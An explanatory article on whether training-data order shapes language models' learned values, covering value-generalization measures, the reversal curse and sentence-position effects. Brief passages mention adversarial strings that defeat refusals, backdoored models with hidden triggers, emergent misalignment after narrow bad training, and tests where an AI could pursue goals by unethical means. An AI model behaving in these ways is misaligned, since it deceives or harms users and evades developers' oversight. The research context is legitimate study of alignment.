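# Does the order of training content change the values a language model learns?

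## How training data is ordered, and how a model's values are measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities, and training adjusts the weights using very large amounts of text. Developers usually shuffle the text first, assuming that its content matters a great deal but its order hardly matters. This assumption has a long track record for a model's skill at predicting text, but researchers have only begun to test it for a model's values, such as whether the model puts honesty ahead of pleasing the user.

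### From next-token prediction to reinforcement learning

When a language model trains on the sentence "The pharmacist checked the dose," it receives "The pharmacist checked the" and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 1.39 if "dose" had a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it had 0.5. The model makes a prediction like this for every token in every document, using only the text before it.

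The training program averages the loss over a batch of text and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise that average fastest. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction: new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η is the learning rate. AdamW, the usual method for large models, also adjusts each step using running averages of earlier gradients. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), which describes a family of open models, gives typical figures. The 7-billion-weight version took 1.1 million steps, each on a batch of about 20 million tokens, or roughly 22 trillion tokens in total.

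All of that was pretraining, the first and largest stage. In midtraining, the team continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents, code and records of AI agents at work. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to a reference model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the update makes the successful ones more likely.

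Labs arrange post-training in different ways. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models whose post-training includes both DPO and reinforcement learning. For its largest model, the K2 Team first trained five separate specialists with reinforcement learning, then merged them into one model and finished with SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so an experimenter can directly control only the order of the tasks.

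### Why developers shuffle

If all the legal documents arrive in one block, every gradient in that block moves the model towards legal prose, and the next block moves it somewhere else. Shuffling makes each batch a small sample of the whole collection. *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* (2023) recounts that practitioners found shuffled passes through the data to work better than independent random draws before anyone had a theory of it. *Stochastic Learning under Random Reshuffling with Constant Step-sizes* (2018) gives part of the explanation. A shuffled pass uses each example exactly once, so at any fixed setting of the weights, the differences between the individual gradients and the dataset average cancel over the pass. However, *AsGrad* (2023) cautions that the theoretical guarantees lag behind the practice.

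Large training runs usually make only one pass over the data. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) explain in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that rereading old text is inefficient while new text is plentiful. New text is becoming less plentiful relative to training budgets, which are growing faster than the stock of public human writing. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, and that this value fell in later passes. They also found that the arrangement of repeats had a large effect. With the same repeat counts, replaying portions of the data back to back instead of spreading the repeats out raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text.

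In a single pass, the model is trained on each document only once, with the weights it has at that point. No later pass evens out the effect of where the document happened to fall in the order.

### Five places where order can change

The following invented example applies to all five. Wren, a small pharmacy's AI assistant, gave a customer the wrong dose and reported the mistake before anyone noticed.

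Order can vary within a fact, a document or a response. A fact can be written as "Wren is the assistant that reported its own mistake" or "The assistant that reported its own mistake is Wren". A model trained on only one order often cannot complete the other, a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. In a document such as a news article about the incident, the writer can give Wren's reason (customers rely on the dose being right) before describing what Wren did, or leave it to the last paragraph. In a response to a pharmacist who asks it to keep the mistake out of the log, Wren can refuse and then explain, or explain first and refuse at the end.

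The other two places where order can vary are between texts within a run and between training stages. Within a run, a developer can shuffle five hundred such conversations or arrange them as a curriculum, with the plain cases first and the cases where honesty has a downside last. Across stages, the developer can put the news article in midtraining and the conversations in SFT, or the other way round.

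Reordering the statements in a training text changes which predictions the model is trained to make. For two statements a and b, probability theory gives p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b | a) = p(b) × p(a | b), so a perfect predictor would do equally well with either order. But an actual model is trained only on the conditional probabilities for the order in its text. For example, if a refusal comes before the reason for it, the model is trained to predict the refusal from the request alone, whereas putting the reason first trains it to predict the refusal from both the request and the reason.

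Reordering whole texts doesn't change what the model has to predict in each one, but it changes the model's weights when it reaches that text. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of a batch, and H the matrix that describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Taking one plain gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B gives slightly different weights from taking them in the reverse order. To leading order, the difference is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Because η is small, the difference from one swap is tiny, but such differences may not cancel over a million steps. The effect may also be larger in practice than the formula suggests. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) argues that with an optimizer that remembers past gradients, the effect grows with η rather than η².

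### What counts as a value, and how to measure one

Researchers in this field treat values as patterns in behaviour and leave open what goes on inside the model. Value generalization is how a model's learned priorities show up in situations that its training examples did not cover. To measure it, an experimenter trains a model on examples of a behaviour in one domain and counts how often that behaviour appears in another. For example, a model might be trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on home repair questions. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates. The in-domain rate is the share of responses that show the trained behaviour on questions like those in training, and the out-of-domain rate is the share that show it on questions from a domain absent from training.

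Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how far each model then favoured other values. They used 66 values drawn from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. If the base model sides with another value in a fraction a of test scenarios and the trained model does so in a fraction a′, the score is (a′ − a)/(1 − a) for a rise and (a′ − a)/a for a fall. A rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.5 because training closed half of the gap to 100%, and a fall from 40% to 20% scores −0.5.

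The experiments on ordering rely on three kinds of test.

The harmful response rate is the simplest measure. Experimenters send the model harmful requests that were not in its training data and count how many it complies with. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used four public collections of such requests and added a harder version, in which an algorithm searches for a string of characters that overcomes the model's refusals. A low harmful response rate alone is weak evidence of a model's values, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly, so they also sent harmless requests and counted how many the model refused.

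A model's refusals do not show why it refuses. Wren's five hundred conversations might teach it honesty or teach it to protect the pharmacy from lawsuits, because admitting the mistake serves both aims in every conversation. Telling the two motives apart requires a scenario where they lead to different answers, such as one where admitting the mistake exposes the pharmacy to a claim. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user about to meet the board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. A grading model scores each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).

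Asking a model which values it prefers is no substitute for observing its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared how two models ranked values when asked with the ranking implied by their choices in dilemmas. The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A third kind of test checks whether the model follows rules that no training example demonstrated. The midtraining experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* included one: the researchers left out safety training, then sent prompts aimed at individual clauses of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The public web may have contained those rules, so "never demonstrated" can only mean that they were absent from the examples the experimenters added. Grading is another weakness. When Zhang and colleagues had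 three models judge compliance with the same Model Spec, each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together reached a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Using the same judge for both training orders cancels some of this problem, but a difference of a few points between the orders is worth checking with a second judge.

### What else changes when the order changes

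The most obvious confound in comparing training orders is the amount of data. Sam and colleagues began adding safety text at different points of pretraining, so the models that started earlier also saw more of it. They acknowledge this and reply that more safety text did not consistently make a model safer, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A curriculum that puts the hardest examples last can also change the content a model sees, if the comparison stops before the model reaches them. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) checked for this by taking the data that a curriculum had used up to the point where it performed best, shuffling it and training again. The shuffled subset beat the ordinary random baseline, and the ordered version beat the shuffled subset, so both the selection of data and its order helped.

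Recency is another factor, because no later training has weakened what the model learned last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a model trained on documents about compassion after its pretraining, and acknowledges that this material may be more salient because the model learned it last.

How much a document changes a model's weights also depends on the learning rate. In the K2 Team's 7-billion-weight model, the rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ throughout the main part of pretraining and a tenth of that in the last three stages of midtraining, so the same document would change the weights far less in those stages. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested different schedules while holding fixed the total computation and the amount of specialised mathematical text. When the learning rate fell steadily, introducing the mathematics early and mixing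 it with general text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, the reverse was true. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also found that the best tenth of a run in which to insert high-quality data depends on the learning rate schedule and can fall well before the end. Both results concern prediction loss, but nothing in them suggests that values would be exempt.

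The format of training data often depends on the stage, since midtraining uses documents and SFT uses conversations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) turned documents about Claude's constitution into conversations with the same content and trained separate models on each. The models trained on documents learned the facts better, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. Swapping the stages of Wren's article and Wren's conversations would therefore test the order of the two formats as much as the order of the two lessons.

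Sorting also changes which examples share a batch. In *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, putting short examples first seemed to help slightly. The gain came from the change in batch groupings, which lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.175, while the short-to-long order itself raised it by 0.120.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that in-domain and out-of-domain rates rise and fall together, close to a straight line once each rate is converted to a position on the normal curve: Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(in-domain). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along this line. A reordering that makes a model learn the training content less thoroughly would also lower its out-of-domain rate, which could be mistaken for a change in generalization. A fair comparison therefore uses runs with equal in-domain rates.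 The line is only a rough guide, since its predictions of unsafe behaviour for a model left out of the fit had a median R² of 0.67.

### What a clean test needs

A controlled test trains two models on identical content in identical amounts, with the same format and learning-rate schedule, and changes only the order. Even then, moving an example later makes it more recent and, if the learning rate is falling, also reduces how much it changes the model's weights. To separate these two effects, the experimenter has to try several positions or more than one schedule.

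A test of data order also needs several training seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the shuffle and often the initial weights. Two random shuffles of the same data already give somewhat different models, so a deliberate order has to make a larger difference than reshuffling does. Sampling several answers from one trained model does not measure the variation between training runs. The five seeds behind the harmful response rates of Sam and colleagues appear to be sampling seeds, since the spread across them disappears when the model generates its answers deterministically.

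The evaluation has to differ from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios built to resemble their own test, in which an AI can reach its goal by unethical means. Misconduct fell on that test but not on separate automated audits. Researchers can measure how far a test is from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on narrow bad examples. It compares the original model's internal activations on each test prompt with their average over the training prompts. In all twelve settings tested, the bad behaviour appeared less on prompts that were further from that average.

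Elgaar and Amiri come close to isolating the effect of order. They took one fixed set of 2,048-token samples, kept every training setting the same, and compared a random order with three sorted ones over 300 billion tokens. But sorting also changed when text from different sources appeared, with computer code coming early in one of the orders. Their benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not values. They trained three seeds only for the two smallest models, of 14 and 31 million weights, and the compute required at one billion weights limited them to two of the four orders.

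## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

A single fact is the smallest unit a developer can reorder, and its order can determine whether a model can recall it from a given prompt. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts written in one direction and found that the models almost never completed them in the other. The experiments mostly concern knowledge, but documents meant to teach a model its values also rely on sentences that link a name to a description, such as "Wren is the assistant that reported its own mistake".

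### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, so the facts about them could not have been in any model's training data. One set of 30 facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another 30 always put the description first. A third set appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and then asked it about the first two sets in new wording.

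When the question followed the trained order, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts and the exact description for 50.0% of the name-first ones. Descriptions are longer, so they are harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the trained order, the model scored 0.1% on the description-first facts and 0.0% on the name-first ones. Given a description from a name-first fact, it did not assign the correct name a detectably higher probability than a random name from the training set. That held in all twelve training runs, across four model sizes. Enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents did not help, and Llama models failed in the same way.

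The team also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the gap on those pairs is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%. This is weaker evidence than the results on invented facts, because the researchers could not see how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4's training to protect privacy may also have suppressed some answers, but the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

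### Why the reverse direction gets no training signal

Let a stand for "Wren" and b for "the assistant that reported its own mistake". When a model trains on "a is b", it predicts the name from any preceding text, then predicts each word of the description given the name. If we ignore the word "is", the loss is −log p(a) − log p(b | a). Answering the question "Which assistant reported its own mistake?" depends on p(a | b), which does not appear in that loss.

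Probability theory links p(a | b) to p(b | a), but a language model computes p(a | b) separately, by running the text of b through its weights. The gradient adjusts those weights only to raise p(a) and p(b | a), so any improvement in p(a | b) would be a side effect. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about b to the model's internal representation of a, but not information about a to its representation of b.

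Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of the reversal curse for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training only on forward facts (a to b), the weights linking each b to its own a are no larger than those linking it to any other a, so the correct name gets the same score as every wrong one.

A real model can do worse than chance. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the celebrity test on Gemini 1.5 Flash as a choice among four names. Guessing would score 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It always favoured names it had been trained to predict after a description, whatever the question was.

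### Reversing a fact in the prompt

The same models easily reverse a fact when the prompt contains it. Berglund and colleagues put each statement in the prompt after three worked examples, and GPT-3 reversed 97% to 100% of them, depending on model size. In a harder test, Lampinen and colleagues put the whole celebrity training set in the prompt, and the model still scored close to the maximum. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can attend to the name and the description together while it answers. When it is tested after fine-tuning, the prompt contains only the description, so the model has to recall the name from its weights.

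Lampinen and colleagues used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and to draw inferences from each document in light of the others. Adding this text to the fine-tuning data brought reversal accuracy close to the level reached when the facts were given in the prompt.

They also found an exception to the curse. After ordinary fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about a connected system of 110 invented categories, models reversed some facts at a rate above chance. Related facts may help a model infer the reverse of a fact it has learned. For example, "eagles have wings" helps a model get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird". If so, an AI described in many connected documents would suffer less from the curse than one described in isolated sentences.

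### Name-first and description-first documents

Name-first documents prepared models better for multiple-choice questions than description-first documents did. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and also tested them with four-option questions. Models that had read name-first documents chose the right answer 65% to 78% of the time in both directions, although they still could not produce the name unaided. Models that had read description-first documents scored 22% to 31%, about chance, yet they answered the direct question "who is the person who did this?" correctly 85% to 94% of the time.

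To find out why, the researchers asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, even when the question began with a description. A model that has read only description-first documents cannot recall the right description from a name, so it makes mistakes when it starts from the names in the options. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed a certain symphony, but it wrote that another person on the list had composed it and chose that person. Lin and colleagues tried several changes to training, but these hardly reduced the problem.

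This is a reason to make the AI's name the subject of sentences in documents about it. A model that has read only "the assistant that reported its own mistake is Wren" may answer a direct question about the incident but fail to use the fact when a task begins with Wren's name.

### Remedies that change the text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the missing direction as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. "Daphne Barrington directed the film" becomes "film the directed Daphne Barrington", so a model predicting from left to right learns to predict the name from the description. Names are kept intact because a model trained on "Barrington Daphne" does not learn to produce the name in its normal order. In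 a test with made-up symbols, models trained with plain word reversal solved 95.8% of cases with two-word names but 2.0% with five-word names, while models trained with names intact solved all cases of both lengths.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model this way raised its accuracy at naming the invented celebrities, given their descriptions, from 0% to 89.7%. It barely helped the model produce a long description from a name, because the description itself had been scrambled. Cutting the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the segments raised accuracy on this second task from 4% to 70%.

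Even with reversed text, a model learns only the predictions it was trained to make. A model trained on reversed biographies could name 99% of people from six details but none from their birth date alone. The name came after all the details in the reversed text, so the model had learned to predict it from the whole set. Reversal helped much less during pretraining than during fine-tuning. For real celebrities, a 1.4-billion-weight model pretrained with reversed text named the child of a given parent on its first attempt 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained normally with the same amount of computation.

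Ma and colleagues tried to teach models the reverse direction without training them on reversed facts. Their "identity bridge" adds statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". A 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on these and on facts like "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" could name Bob's wife about half of the time, but almost never without the added statements. They prove that, in a one-layer model, the added statements lead gradient descent to a solution that also contains the reverse links.

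In the real model, this remedy is fragile. The simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all, and about 60% of the time it led the model to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The best result required six copies of each forward fact. Accuracy was close to 100% when every name was a single token but fell to about 10% with three-token names.

### Remedies that change the prediction task

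Another approach keeps the text the same but changes what the model predicts. In blank infilling, the training program hides a stretch of text and the model fills it in using the words on both sides. Hiding the name a in "a is b" therefore trains the model to predict a from b. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared blank infilling with next-token prediction, using the same models and celebrity data. Two versions of a model called GLM reached 88% and 74% in the reverse direction with blank infilling, and 0% with next-token prediction.

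The team then adapted Llama models to a similar task, which raised their reverse accuracy from 0% to about 70%. Description-first facts were again the exception, because the correct description became more probable but the models hardly ever produced it exactly. Reasoning also improved little. On mathematics problems rewritten to run backwards from the answer, accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

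Masked diffusion models use this kind of training throughout. They learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, and they write by starting with a fully hidden text and filling it in over several steps. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *DiffER* that the curse is weaker in these models but still present. They trained the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on statements of the form "A's parent is B". It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.7% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9% of the time. However, it also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which runs in the trained direction with different wording, so some of the apparent failure to reverse is sensitivity to phrasing.

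*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap in the usual explanation for this advantage. Hiding a in "a is b" trains the model to predict a when b is on its right. The masking task alone does not explain why this training should carry over to the reverse question, where b is on the left.

Their answer is a proof about a one-layer model. When the model fills a blank at position i, a token b at position j adds α(i, j) × Y(a, b) to the score for a. Y(a, b) is the stored strength with which b supports a, and it is the same wherever b appears. The attention weight α(i, j) depends on position and determines how much of that support reaches the blank. Training on the forward sentence raises Y(a, b), which the reverse question also uses. They prove that a small update to these stored strengths from the forward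 sentence also lowers the loss on the reverse question.

In the one-layer experiments, the diffusion model scored 34% to 56% when tested in reverse, depending on the length of the text, while a next-token model scored 0%. On the shortest texts, the diffusion model's score ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% when only the method of encoding position changed. The lowest score came from the method that mixes position into the stored support, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of".

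### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions may have learned a single fact that it can recall from either direction, or two separate associations. To find out which, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions and other facts in only one, then tested whether the models could reverse the one-direction facts. Ordinary next-token models scored close to 0%.

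They compared these with two kinds of masked training. Masked language modelling hides random tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. The other method keeps next-token prediction but puts a partly masked copy of the sentence before the full one, so the model can use later words to predict earlier ones. The researchers then repeated the training without ever masking the source, the entity that comes first in the forward fact.

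| Test facts | Masked language modelling | Next-token training with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't compare the methods fairly on the two language datasets, because the masked language model had 340 million weights and the next-token model had 4 billion. The last column matters more because it shows that seeing text on both sides did not help with reversal unless the model sometimes had to predict the source. For masked language modelling on the simple symbols, predicting the source was not enough, and only hiding both the source and the target worked reliably.

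A further test showed that what a model learns closely follows what it is trained to predict. The researchers trained a masked model on "A > B" without ever hiding B, then asked it to complete "A >". It scored 0%, even though it had seen B at every training step. They connect this with post-training, where many developers compute the loss only on the assistant's response. Material that appears only in the user's messages can influence the model's behavior without the model learning to produce that material as reliably.

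To look for a shared fact inside the models, the team took 20 facts and recorded the internal activations at the point where the model had to supply the missing entity, then measured the angle between the activations for the forward and reverse versions. The two versions have different answers, so their activations would differ somewhat even if the model had stored a single fact, but they should still be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. Instead, the forward and reverse activations were far apart, and no closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts.

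A consistent "reverse this" transformation could still link the two versions. To test for one, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reverse fact from those for its forward version, then trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For the model trained with masked copies, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from the difference between unrelated facts. For the model trained with masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with differences between facts about the same subject.

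Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. This fits the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which Y(a, b) and Y(b, a) are different numbers and masked training can raise both from one sentence. However, the linear classifier that Coda-Forno and colleagues used would miss a more complicated link between the directions. Their paper is also inconsistent about which training method groups facts more strongly by subject, so its account of how the entries are organised is less certain than its finding that they are separate.

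The entries are more than loose associations between words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The researchers acknowledge that this could count as real generalization if judged by behaviour alone.

When the training content concerns values, a developer can easily read too much into a successful fix. Suppose the developer adds reversed sentences, and the model then answers both "What did Wren do after its mistake?" and "Which assistant reported its own mistake?". Two separate stored associations are enough to produce those answers. The answers don't show that the model has one concept of Wren's honesty that would also guide its behaviour in a new situation, or that later training which changed one answer would change the other. Checking for that requires tests that differ in form from the training text.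 Extending the finding from facts to values is also an analogy, since the evidence that models store each direction separately comes from invented names and simple relations.

### Statements about an AI's conduct

No published experiment appears to have directly compared the two orders for statements about an AI's conduct. Such an experiment would train one model on "this assistant reports its mistakes" and another on "the one that reports its mistakes is this assistant", then compare how the two behave.

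Some studies come close. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and tested whether the models could behave as described. In the main tests the prompt contained the chatbot's name, so the model had to go from name to behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested the opposite direction. It trained GPT-4o on similar descriptions of three chatbots, then showed it example responses in one chatbot's style and asked for that chatbot's name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but had trouble with the other two, and it was generally better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. This looks like the reversal curse, but the model also had to match concrete examples to an abstract description, and that alone could explain the failures.

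A similar problem arises when a model has to report on its own training. A model that has learned a behaviour with a hidden trigger can fail to name the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) attributes this failure to the reversal curse and finds that training on flipped question–answer pairs does not reliably fix it.

The closest evidence on behaviour comes from another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, in which they trained Llama models on instructions to answer particular questions with particular answers. One dataset put the question first in each instruction, and the other put the answer first. Each had 1,100 instructions, 1,000 of which came with an example of the question and its answer. On the remaining 100, the models followed more than 80% of the question-first instructions and fewer than 7% of the answer-first ones. The researchers attributed the answer-first successes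 to chance.

Word order may matter much less for an AI's rules than for the facts in this experiment. The answers in the experiment were arbitrary, such as the title of a favourite childhood book, and the model had no other way to get to them from the question. A request to hide a mistake already makes most chat models more likely to refuse. A document that says "refuse when a pharmacist asks you to hide a mistake" may therefore work almost as well as one that says "when a pharmacist asks you to hide a mistake, refuse", which is the order the experiment favours.

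## Where a fact sits in a document, and what shuffling sentences does

A model can also fail to recall a fact even when the question follows the trained direction. If the fact came late in its training document, the model may be able to recite the whole document and still get the question wrong. This is probably because next-token prediction lets a model learn a late fact as the continuation of everything before it. Training on the same facts in several orders reduces the problem, but shuffling sentences can damage a text whose sentences depend on each other.

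### A five-sentence biography

Take an invented biography: "Ruth Adeyemi was born on 4 May 1988. She grew up in Leeds. She studied chemistry. She works for a brewery. She plays the cello." Let n stand for her name and s₁ to s₅ for the five facts. Leaving out the name itself, the training loss is:

−log p(s₁ | n) − log p(s₂ | n, s₁) − … − log p(s₅ | n, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

By the time the model predicts "cello", the text already contains her birth date, home town, degree and employer. If nobody else in the training data has that birth date, the model can predict "cello" from the date alone and bring the loss close to zero without linking the cello to her name. The question "What instrument does Ruth Adeyemi play?" gives only her name, so the answer depends on p(s₅ | n). Her birth date is easier to recall because only her name comes before it.

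If this account is right, moving a sentence to the front of a document should make its content easier to recall, even if the wording stays the same.

### Moving the answer sentence

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, tested this on Llama-2 models. They fine-tuned the models on the summaries of 2,385 Wikipedia articles about films, along with questions and answers about 1,785 of the films. They then asked questions about 500 other films whose summaries were also in the training data. They moved the opening sentence of every summary to a later place, up to the fifth, and trained a separate model for each place. All the test questions were about that sentence. Accuracy dropped markedly once the sentence was no longer first. Models with 13 and 70 billion weights did better than the 7-billion one at every position, but their accuracy also dropped.

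The published version of the study, by Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025), added newer models and moved sentences the other way, from later in each article to the front. Moving the third sentence raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on questions about it from 27.2% to 38.6%, and moving the fifth raised accuracy from 22.4% to 37.2%. These figures come from single training runs, but the gains are large. Harder facts in later sentences can't explain them, because the questions stayed the same.

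The models had memorised the articles almost perfectly, with a perplexity on the full text close to 1.00, the lowest possible value. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the moved sentence without the sentences that had preceded it in training. Predictions were worse the later the sentence had appeared in the article, as expected if the model had learned it as a continuation of those preceding sentences.

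Longer training did not reliably improve accuracy on later facts. Doubling it improved Llama-2 mainly on facts in the first position, although another model, Zephyr, also improved on later ones. The effect of position was stronger in longer documents. It also appeared with yes/no questions, where accuracy on the last fact was close to chance.

### Shuffling sentences and adding noise

Saito and colleagues compared three remedies that need no new text. Sentence shuffling puts a document's sentences in a new random order each time the model trains on it. Attention dropout randomly prevents the model from using some earlier tokens. Denoising training replaces 20% of the input tokens with random ones but keeps the original text as the prediction target. With denoising, the model might have to predict "cello" in the biography after "She grew up in carpet", so it can't rely on any one earlier detail.

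The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on the original articles, by the position of the sentence that contained the answer.

| Training method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| Sentence shuffling | 51.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| Attention dropout | 58.6 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
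| Denoising | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 | 30.4 |

The drop after the first column overstates the effect of position, because opening sentences tend to state simpler facts. Comparing methods within a column avoids this problem. All three methods beat ordinary training at every position, and using them together raised the average to 36.0%. Even so, storing facts in the weights worked much worse than putting the article in the prompt. With ChatGPT as the grader, Llama-2 7B scored 90.6% with the article in its prompt, while the best fine-tuned model scored 50.8%.

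Shuffling worked less well on a set of 3,000 invented biographies with nine facts each. It raised accuracy on the last fact, a hobby, from 78.7% to 91.9%, but lowered accuracy on the first, a birthday, from 98.4% to 75.8%. The average hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the shuffled models had not finished learning the material. Denoising averaged 97.6%, and its accuracy varied little with position.

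They also name two risks of shuffling. It can separate a sentence from the context that gives it meaning, for example in the steps of a procedure, and it doesn't remove misleading cues within a sentence. Their results on medical text are consistent with the first risk. After training on long answers from US health websites, the model gave exactly correct answers 5.6% of the time with shuffling, 8.9% with ordinary training, and 10.9% with denoising.

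Performance drops similarly when a model works from a document in its prompt. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to support their summaries with quotations. When the training documents kept their sections in order, 78.4% of the passages Llama 3.1 8B quoted appeared word for word in the source. When the sections were shuffled, 54.5% did, which was still better than the 43.9% before fine-tuning.

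### Several versions of one biography

The idea that a model needs to see a fact in varied forms goes back to experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order and gave the person's name only in the first. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. They then changed the biographies but kept the model and training settings the same.

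| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One version, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One version, one random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewrites, fixed order | 41% |
| Five rewrites, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The last two rows nearly isolate the effect of order. Each person has five rewrites in both cases, and only the order of the sentences differs.

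The second row is the exception, since a random order made recall worse. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that it makes the facts harder to extract, but another of their measurements suggests why. They trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal activations just before the first fact in a biography, when the model had processed only the name. With the fixed order, in which the birth date came first for everyone, the classifier always identified the first token of the date but identified the employer only about 2% of the time. With one random order per person, it was right 26.1% of the time for the birth date, 19.2% for the birth city and 21.4% for the employer.

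These figures are close to what we would expect if the model linked each name only to the fact immediately after it. The birth city comes first for one person in six, and for everyone else a guess is right 2.5% of the time. The expected score is therefore 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.025, or about 19%.

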